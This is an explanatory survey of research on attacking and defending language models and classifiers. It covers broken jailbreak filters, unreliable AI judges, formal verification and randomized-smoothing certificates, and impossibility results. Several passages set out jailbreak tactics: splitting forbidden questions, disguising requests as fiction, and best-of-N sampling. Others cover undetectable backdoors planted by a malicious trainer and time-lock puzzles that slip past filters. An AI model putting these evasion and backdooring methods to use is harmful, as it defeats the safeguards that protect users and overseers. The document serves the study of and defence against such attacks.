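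These rates overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. Their attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal. The test sets also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues still regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers. The twelve also did not include Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic built for its own models and opened to outside red teams. Still, the experiment strongly undermines the designers' claims that attacks on their defences had near-zero success rates.

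### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue in *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that these failures have deeper causes than careless testing. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that adversarial machine learning for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress".

Jailbreaks are harder to define than image attacks. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Someone without expert knowledge can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but doesn't show a new weakness. The goal of a prompt injection is often clearer, since a tester can check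 whether the assistant sent the forbidden email, but the attacker can still use any wording.

An unclear goal makes both attacks and defences harder to develop. A program can improve an image attack by making small changes to pixels that increase the penalty ℓ. Words can't be changed by small amounts, and no formula defines "harmful", so programs that attack language models optimise crude substitutes, such as the chance that the model begins its answer by agreeing. Image researchers could base certified defences such as randomized smoothing on an exact limit on how much an attacker changes the image, but Rando and colleagues see "little hope" of defences with a principled foundation for language models.

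Defences are also hard to evaluate. Companies update their models without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last month's experiment on the same system. A single test also doesn't show whether a defence has kept the model useful, because people use chatbots for an open-ended range of tasks.

Rando and the others list four views that oppose theirs.

One argument is that the field is at last working on the right problem. On this view, small changes to pictures were always a simplified exercise, and researchers who want clear-cut results could set similar exercises for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. This is a good defence of studying real jailbreaks, but it does little to help researchers measure progress, and anyone who makes it has to accept that language models still lack such an exercise. Rando and colleagues would like researchers to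 do both kinds of work and to state which kind each paper is. That seems sensible, since a fixed exercise would at least let researchers check whether a new defence beats an old one.

Others think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, while an image model must still recognise real guacamole. This may hold for a narrow target, such as one particular document that the model must never reproduce, but it fails for dangerous knowledge in general. An attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones, and a model that refused them all would be useless for chemistry homework. Some researchers hope to detect harmful intent in the model's internal activity instead. Circuit Breakers is a defence of this type, and Nasr and colleagues broke it every time.

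The third view is that layers of imperfect safeguards can make failure rare enough, even without a guarantee. Rando and the others accept that such systems have clearly protected users, but object that outsiders can't rigorously test systems that are complicated and secret. A company may reasonably release a model with such safeguards. But if the system's safety depends on keeping its design hidden, outsiders have to take the company's word for it, and they don't have a safety guarantee they can check.

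Finally, some researchers argue that the field is already making progress, because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that average behaviour may have improved while the worst case has barely changed. By their standard, a model that can be broken with prolonged effort is still broken. However, the time testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose from minutes to hours, which matters when defending against criminals who give up quickly. "Not making any progress" is therefore too strong as a description of the effort attackers need, though it is close to true of guarantees for all inputs.

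### When the judge is also a model

Because human review is slow and expensive, most jailbreak studies use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how well these AI judges assess answers produced by attacks. The team attacked four open-weight models (which anyone can download) in five ways and collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People then rated each answer on a five-point scale, and the team compared these ratings with the verdicts of four other judges.

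The human raters considered only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers harmful. The four other judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. One of them got only 45% right for one combination of model and attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

The sample contained only answers that had already fooled or convinced one judge, and left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. These numbers therefore don't mean that AI judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. The finding applies to the difficult cases, but those cases determine an attack's reported success rate.

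Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. An attacker who tries 10,000 times then has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if the model never gives harmful help. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful, but it came last after the team corrected for the judge's false alarms. The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The team also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before declaring the model broken.

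Judges can also miss real jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did, so a reader can't assume that every published success rate is too high. Judge error doesn't account for the twelve broken defences either, because Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their attacks weren't exploiting the scoring.

Human raters judged whether a model was trying to comply, not whether the instructions it gave would work, so even a confirmed jailbreak may have given the attacker nothing useful.

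### Measuring robustness by the attacker's costs

A success rate doesn't distinguish a model that fails on the first attempt from one that fails on the tenth. Cryptographers instead judge a code by how much computation it takes to break. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, on average, before half of the harmful requests succeed.

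One study tested ten open-weight models with three attacks. The attack that needs the least computation wraps a request in ready-made templates, the second has another language model rewrite the request, and the one that needs the most uses gradients to search for effective text. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, the computation needed to reach 50% success rose twentyfold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for the templates. After ten attempts, the templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest version.

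Much of the twentyfold increase probably comes from the model's size rather than greater resistance to attack. The largest version has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each query takes about 15 times as much computation, and the gradient attack uses nearly all of its computation on such queries. The measure still captures how much computation an attacker would need, but it can't separate the model's resistance from the computation needed to run it.

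Ehghaghi and colleagues followed one model, Tulu 3, through successive stages of training. It was most robust after it had learned to imitate good answers, when attack templates succeeded on 50% of requests. Further training on human preferences raised the success rate to 67%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 90%. Developers normally release the final version, so a robustness test from an earlier stage could badly mislead anyone who wants to certify the model.

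Dedicated safety training also had mixed effects. The rewriting attack succeeded on 75% of requests to a safety-trained version of Qwen3, down from 98%, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the safety training used attacks written in natural language, so the model never learned to resist the odd strings of characters that the gradient attack produces. Protection also varied by subject. Template attacks took about five times as much computation to reach 50% success for harassment as for cybercrime.

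The attacks needed very little computation. A full run of the gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. The experiment covered only small models and at most ten steps per attack, relied on an AI judge, and left out adaptive attacks, which would probably have reduced the computation further. Counting operations also leaves out human ingenuity, which proved most effective against the twelve defences and can produce a jailbreak without any computing power.

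## Mathematical proofs about a model's outputs

A correct certificate proves that a network does not fail on any input in a set, so a cleverer attack within that set cannot overturn it as it could a test result. Let f be the network, X the set of inputs, and S the outputs that count as failures, such as wrong labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the claim to prove is that f(x̃) is not in S for any x̃ in X.

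Researchers have two main ways to prove such a claim. Bound propagation calculates a range that must contain every output the network can produce from X. Randomized smoothing turns the network into a voting system and proves, with a small stated chance of error, that the vote will not change.

### Carrying a range through a network

A neural network is built from simple units called neurons. In the common ReLU type, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A tiny network with one input x and two such neurons, a and b, could look like this:

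a = max(0, x + 1)

b = max(0, x)

y = a − b + 0.5

Let the output y be the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, so the network makes a mistake when y is negative. The original input is x = 0, and the attacker can change it to any value between −1 and 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation carries this range forward one step at a time. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does a, and b lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is then 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the upper bound is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. This range includes negative numbers, so the method can't certify the network.

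In fact y never falls below 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because the method let a and b take their extreme values independently. But a is 0 only when x is −1, and b is 1 only when x is 1, so a can't be 0 while b is 1. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, and the excess width grows until the final range is useless.

Branch-and-bound tightens the result by splitting the problem into pieces. This problem can be split at x = 0, where b switches on. For x between −1 and 0, a lies between 0 and 1 and b is 0, so y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. For x between 0 and 1, a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Both ranges are positive, which proves that no permitted input causes a mistake.

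One cut was enough here, but each neuron that can switch on or off may need its own cut, and each cut can double the number of pieces. Fifty such neurons could produce about a quadrillion pieces. (The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.)

Better tools need fewer cuts because they bound each value with straight lines instead of plain ranges. In the example, a equals x + 1 throughout, and b is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining its values at the two ends of x's range. So y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5, or x/2 + 1, which is never below 0.5. This proves the claim without any cuts, because the lines preserve the fact that a and b depend on the same x.

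A tool is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it eventually settles every question. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025) that complete methods struggle with large networks, while incomplete ones handle larger networks but sometimes fail to prove a true claim. An "unknown" result from an incomplete tool therefore isn't evidence that the network is unsafe.

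### What the tools can settle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests verification tools on the same networks and questions, with a time limit and computers of equal cost. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives its results on some of the tasks.

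| Task | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filtering sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
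| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall 94% is not a success rate for AI models in general, because almost a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence filters and some of the other sets leave out cases that simple methods can already prove.

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow the attacker to change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 questions about them open. That is discouraging for chatbots, because large language models are also transformers. (A rival tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions. But this set contains few if any false claims, so it may not expose a tool that certifies too freely, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other tasks.)

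ACAS Xu, the aircraft task, is the best example of what verification can do. Its 45 networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the flight situation, and scores five possible advisories. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 checks in total. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

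Because the networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, an engineer can write a rule for a whole region of flight situations. For example, the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. A proof then covers every situation in the region, whereas most proofs about images cover only the neighbourhood of one picture. The 47 refutations are also useful because each gives the engineer an exact situation in which a network breaks a rule. But the proofs don't cover faulty sensors or a pilot who ignores the advice.

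For pictures, the accuracy that can be proven is much lower than the accuracy that models achieve under attack. A contributor to the competition trained networks to be easy to certify. One of them classifies 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.49% keep the correct label under any change of up to 8 levels out of 255 in each pixel value. The leading model on RobustBench scores 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attacks with the same limit. A better attack could lower the 73.71%, while the 35.49% is proven for every attack within the limit. Few companies would accept a drop of 36 points in ordinary accuracy for that assurance. Proofs are also slow. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unsettled after 1,000 seconds on each.

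Verification tools have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT did so 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although two researchers had built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Many tools also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so different software can give different results for a case very close to the boundary.

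The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output their proofs in a form that another program can check. Until tools do this, an outsider who wants to rely on a certificate has to trust the tool that produced it or run a second tool.

### Proving that a vote will not change

Bound propagation needs access to the network's internals, and it uses more memory and time as the network grows. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network many times. Most researchers now use the form of it that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

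The method makes many copies of a picture x, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and uses the network f to label them. A new, "smoothed" classifier, g, outputs the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

Let p_A be a lower bound on the chance that f gives a noisy copy the label A, and let p_B be an upper bound on the chance of any other label. If p_A is larger than p_B, the theorem guarantees that g also gives the label A to x + δ for every change δ with

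‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes about 1.96. If all the remaining probability might belong to one other label, then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

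The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and adding δ to x shifts that cloud slightly. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes must agree. The worst case in the proof is a network whose decision boundary is perpendicular to the shift. Even that network gives A more than half of the votes until the shift reaches R. The theorem therefore holds for any f, however large or poorly understood.

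Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. The true probability of that label might still be slightly below 1, because the sample could have missed a rare disagreement. A standard bound for repeated trials gives p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.81, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9.

A radius of 1.9 applies to the combined change across the whole picture, where each value lies between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the attacker changes them all equally, the certificate covers a change of 1.9/√150,528 ≈ 0.005 per value, which is about one level out of 255. If the attacker concentrates on one pixel, the certificate covers turning it from black to white, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, but not doing the same to two pixels, a distance of √6 ≈ 2.45.

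More computation barely increases the radius, which reaches only about 2.2 with a million unanimous copies. Stronger noise would increase it in proportion but would also hide more of the picture from the network. On ImageNet, the best classifiers of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave 49% of pictures a label that was both correct and certified at radius 0.5, but only 19% at radius 2 and 9% at 3.5. Adding adversarial training soon raised these figures to 56%, 28% and 17%. A radius of 0.5 allows an attacker who spreads the change evenly to alter each value by only a third of a level. The standard ImageNet attacks on RobustBench may change each value by four levels, about twelve times as much.

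The certificate also has limits that a company could easily overlook. It applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a company that certifies g and then deploys the faster f has no guarantee. The 99.9% confidence applies to each picture separately, so sampling error could make up to about ten of every 10,000 certificates wrong. Each certificate in the example takes 100,000 runs of the network, although these can run in parallel.

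### Certificates for text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that nobody can verify a model by checking every sequence up to some length, and that a practical proof needs a set of inputs with enough structure to be handled as a whole.

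Language models are also far larger than the models in the competition. Dolcetti and colleagues note that they can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16.

Verifying a small filter is easier than verifying a whole language model. The sentence filters in the competition have only 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. Another program first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The designers of the task reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the filter labels every point in the box correctly. It didn't for 61% of the boxes, even though the designers had trained the filters to resist such changes. A counterexample is a point in the box that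 may not match any real sentence. An attacker may also find a rewording that lands outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which gives a more direct guarantee. It works with any filter that always gives the same answer to the same text. To guard against text added at the end of a harmful request, the system checks the full prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, checking each shortened version, until it has removed a fixed number, such as 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds no more than 20 tokens, one of the checked versions is the original request. So a filter that detects 90% of plain harmful requests will still catch at least 90% of them after the attack, whatever the added tokens are.

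This protection takes 21 checks per prompt. If the attacker can insert extra tokens anywhere, the system has to check every combination of deletions. For a 60-token prompt, that means 36,051 checks to cover up to three inserted tokens, and nearly 8 quadrillion to cover up to 20. More checks also produce more false positives. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on such similar texts are probably related, so the actual rate should be lower.

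An attacker can get around the guarantee by rewriting the request, for example by disguising it as fiction or splitting it into innocent questions. The proof depends on recovering a plain request that the filter recognises, and the rewritten version may not contain one.

Other methods adapt randomized smoothing to text. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists versions that swap words for synonyms, hide random tokens, or change random characters. The arithmetic is simplest for hiding tokens. Suppose a filter classifies many copies of a 100-token prompt, each showing only ten tokens chosen at random, and follows the majority vote. If an attacker replaces three tokens, 73% of the copies show none of them, so the attack can change at most 27% of the votes. If the filter would have flagged 80% of the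 copies of a harmful prompt without the attack, it still blocks the prompt. But replacing seven tokens could affect 53% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the result against more than six replacements. A jailbreak that wraps the request in a paragraph of role play changes far more tokens than that. The filter also has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its text.

Conversations are harder still, because the attacker can choose each message after seeing the last reply. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe on each turn, multiplying these chances gives a lower bound of 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty. Liu and colleagues improve on this by sorting the states of a conversation into clusters. They estimate the chance of staying safe within each cluster and during a move between clusters, then multiply these chances along the worst route. In their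 worked example, a 20-turn conversation with three moves has a bound of 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 ≈ 0.24, compared with 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 for simple multiplication.

The team applied the method to six models from 2023 and 2024, with an attacker who could make up to five character edits to each message. GPT-4o had the highest bounds, 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. For LLaMA-2, an older open-weight model, the bound fell from 0.36 at five turns to 0.02 at twenty. The computation for an open model took about two and a half hours on one powerful graphics processor. But even a bound of 0.55 allows failures in up to 45% of five-turn conversations, which is too many to call a model safe.

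Even these numbers are better read as estimates than as proofs. The definition is based on the worst edit in the worst state, but the team took about 100 random samples per cluster, which can easily miss it. The clusters came from 500 harmless conversations, so they may not include the states an attacker would steer the model into. The results also don't match the formulas. The team's final formula multiplies the cluster bound by a factor of at most 1 for every move, so it should never give a higher value than the cluster bound alone. But for LLaMA-2 at five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the final formula and 0.34 for the clusters alone.

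Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee covers only small edits, not changes of meaning. They also tested the models with a series of increasingly harmful questions, and every model stayed safe more often than its bound required. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials. But the questions followed fixed templates, which is a weaker attack than one that adapts to the model's replies. The paper cites success rates above 70% for human red-teamers who attacked defended models over several turns.

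### When a wrong answer has a certificate

In an ICML position paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object to the way researchers present certificates and argue that certified robustness "Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

Their main objection is that a certificate shows that an answer will stay the same, not that it is right. They imagine a classifier that gives every picture the same label and does so for 75% of each picture's noisy copies. Randomized smoothing would certify every picture, although the classifier would be useless. An attacker can exploit this by pushing a picture so far into the wrong class that its wrong label also gets a certificate. This problem is easy to miss in academic tests because researchers know the correct labels and count only the certificates that agree with them, whereas a deployed system does not have the correct labels to check against.

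Certificates may also help attackers. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 1.9 knows that no smaller change will work, and can start searching just outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted people to have access to certificates. They add that an attacker can use a kind of change that the certificate doesn't measure. For example, rotating a picture slightly can alter many pixel values greatly while leaving the object obvious to a person. A company that drops its other protections because it trusts the word "guarantee" could also end up less secure than it was before certification.

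The paper argues that partial protection may be worse than none because it can create false confidence. That could happen, but it is a prediction about how companies behave, and the paper includes no measurements of it. A company can also reduce the risk by stating exactly which changes the certificate covers.

An attacker who wants a wrong label with a large certified radius has to make a large change to the picture. Suppose the original picture has the right label with a certified radius r, and the altered picture has a wrong label with a certified radius r′. Every picture within r of the original must get the right label, and every picture within r′ of the altered one must get the wrong label, so the two regions can't overlap. The attacker must therefore have moved the picture by at least r + r′. If an operator rejects every answer with a certified radius below 0.5, an attacker who starts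 from a picture with a radius of 0.5 has to make a change of at least 1.0 to get a wrong answer accepted. The operator will also reject more harmless pictures under this rule.

An attacker who knows the radius still can't succeed inside it. An attacker with full access to the model could calculate the radius, though a company has little reason to print it beside every answer. The operator can make a useful claim without knowing the right label of each new picture, because the 49% on ImageNet counts only correct labels. If new pictures resemble the test pictures, about half of them will get the right label however an attacker alters them within a radius of 0.5.

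These replies all assume that the attacker starts from an ordinary input that the model handles correctly, but someone who writes a jailbreak from scratch has no such starting point. A certificate that the model's answer will stay the same after a few spelling changes could then apply to a harmful answer as easily as to a refusal.

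## Proofs that some guarantees cannot be had

Better tools may close some of the gaps that certificates leave, but researchers have proved that others will remain whatever tools people build. Each proof rests on assumptions. Most concern the worst case, showing that some network or model exists on which every method of a given kind fails. People easily misremember such a result as a statement about all networks or models.

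### Verification is NP-complete

Verification tools check whether any permitted input makes a network produce a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP, meaning that some of those problems cannot be solved quickly, no tool can be fast on every network.

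The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each variable in the puzzle is true (1) or false (0), and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. A single neuron can handle the clause "p or q or not r":

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r))

Here y is 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to decide whether the total can reach n. The total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly.

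The printed proof contains a minor error. A network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and the part that should force each input x close to 0 or 1 also accepts 0.5. An easy repair is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0. This expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

Counterexamples are always short, but most theorists expect proofs that no bad input exists to be extremely long for some networks. That limits the plan to have verification tools output proofs for another program to check.

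NP-completeness explains why a verification tool may fail to finish, but it doesn't show which real networks will be hard to verify. The proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, and engineers don't build theirs that way. The neurons in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, yet Katz and colleagues proved several of its safety properties because their method could ignore many of the neurons during the search.

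### Noise and large pictures

Randomized smoothing certifies against a limited total change across a picture, whereas attack researchers more often limit the change to each pixel. Suppose an attacker may shift each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour picture by four levels out of 255. The total change could then reach 4 × √150,528, or about 1,552 levels. If the classifier gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is 3.81 times the standard deviation of the noise. Covering this attack would therefore take a standard deviation of 1,552/3.81 ≈ 407 levels, which is more than the full range from black to white, so the noise would obscure the picture. For a 28-by-28 greyscale picture, a standard deviation of about 29 levels would be enough.

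Another kind of noise doesn't solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise that certifies a change of ε per value for every possible network. They proved that for 99% of the values, the average square of the noise must be at least

dε²(1 − δ)/δ², up to a constant factor,

where d is the number of values and δ is the gap between the scores of the top two labels. The strength of the noise therefore has to grow in proportion to √d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that when the noise is independent for each value, the usual bell curve is already about as good as any other choice.

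The reason is that noisy copies of the original picture and of the altered one form two clouds. Some network could tell the clouds apart unless they overlap heavily, so each cloud has to be about as wide as the distance between their centers.

The theorem covers only guarantees that must hold for every possible network, so it does not apply to bound propagation, which uses the internals of one particular network. A designer can also work in a smaller space. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) discards features that hardly vary in the data and adds noise only in the space that remains.

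*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the pessimism to total changes, based on a bound that contains the factor 1/√d. That conclusion is too pessimistic for bell-curve noise of a fixed strength σ per value, because the other factor in the bound then grows like √d and cancels the first, leaving a limit of about 5σ for a picture of any size.

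### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Certificates for ordinary models assume that the developer was trying to make the model robust. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a malicious developer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans, and the company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that works only with a secret key. The key holder can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount. The bank notices nothing when it tests the model on ordinary applications.

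If the bank can only send inputs and read outputs, the company can hide such a backdoor in any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A signature is a code that only a key holder can produce but others can check. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so an auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input.

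Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that even a bank that can inspect the weights and the training data could not detect some tampering without solving a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. This proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. In both cases, the company uses the prescribed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. For one of the two models, the hard problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

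The theorem also restricts certificates. If a training method produces robust models, and a dishonest trainer can make undetectable twins of them in which every input has an adversarial example, then no fast and correct certifier can approve the honest models. It would have to reject the twins, which would expose the backdoor. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it certifies the vote rather than the network that the trainer delivered. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding noise as a remedy, but warn that a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

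Another remedy is to verify the training itself, including the random numbers it uses. This suits a client who only rents computing power, but it is much harder for one who also needs the trainer's expertise.

The paper's theorems prove that some backdoors are undetectable, which is narrower than its conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Later work has found other backdoors that defenders can deal with. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Any procedure that teaches a model the trigger from those examples can also teach it to a defender, who needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used. The defender must have full access to the model and must first obtain representative triggers, which may be the hard part. The theorem does not cover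 attackers who tamper with the random numbers.

Defenders can sometimes disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by using the structure of the correct answers. For example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs. A user can then pick a random r and calculate f(x) as f(x + r) − f(r). The model receives only two random-looking inputs, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. The method fails if the correct answers have no such structure, which is probably the case for most of what people ask a chatbot. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also finds that whether defence is possible depends on the class of function. Against randomly chosen triggers, defence is easier than learning the function from examples, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to hide how a program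 works.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Safety training usually makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one with a small weight α. A prompt changes these weights as evidence changes a belief. If each sentence of a prompt is typically e^β times as likely to come from the bad component, then n sentences multiply the odds of that component by e^(βn). With α at one in a billion and β at 5, five sentences raise the odds to about 72 to 1.

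Their main theorem states that a prompt of

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences can bring the model's behaviour score within ε of the bad component's or lower. Because α appears inside a logarithm, better training buys little. With β at 5, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences.

The theorem assumes that the bad component keeps behaving badly after any prompt, and that each further sentence helps distinguish the two components. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a component from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used that as a stand-in. The original model started to behave like the copy after about three sentences. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but rudeness is a much less serious failure than giving accurate instructions for a weapon.

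Wolf and colleagues conclude that "any realistic alignment process" on a model with fixed weights can be reversed, though their theorem covers only models that satisfy its assumptions. They are too optimistic when they suggest that limiting prompt length might protect a well-trained model. Their formula gives a length that is sufficient for the attacker, but a shorter prompt might also work. Even if the formula were exact, requiring a prompt of 1,000 sentences with β at 5 would take an α of about 10⁻²¹⁷¹.

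The theorem doesn't apply if α is zero, but ordinary training rarely makes any output strictly impossible. It also doesn't cover systems that change the model's internal activity while it runs or check its answers afterwards. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies the usual combination of training that leaves every output possible and filters with limited computing power.

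### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it is much faster than the model and cannot see inside it. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that a sender can make quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The model has time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The puzzle replaces the random choices that go into writing an ordinary prompt, so the filter detects nothing unusual.

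Ball and colleagues construct the model for which this holds, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that no fast external filter works for every model, but they also make the broader claim that filtering without access to a model's internals is "in principle, impossible". They defend this claim by pointing out that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 a seemingly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain let attackers steal over $60 million. This is a good reason to distrust a small, fast filter that guards a far more capable model, but it doesn't prove that every such filter fails.

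A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues choose both the model and the definition of harm in this proof. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem fits their example of a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients better than a recipe for a bomb.

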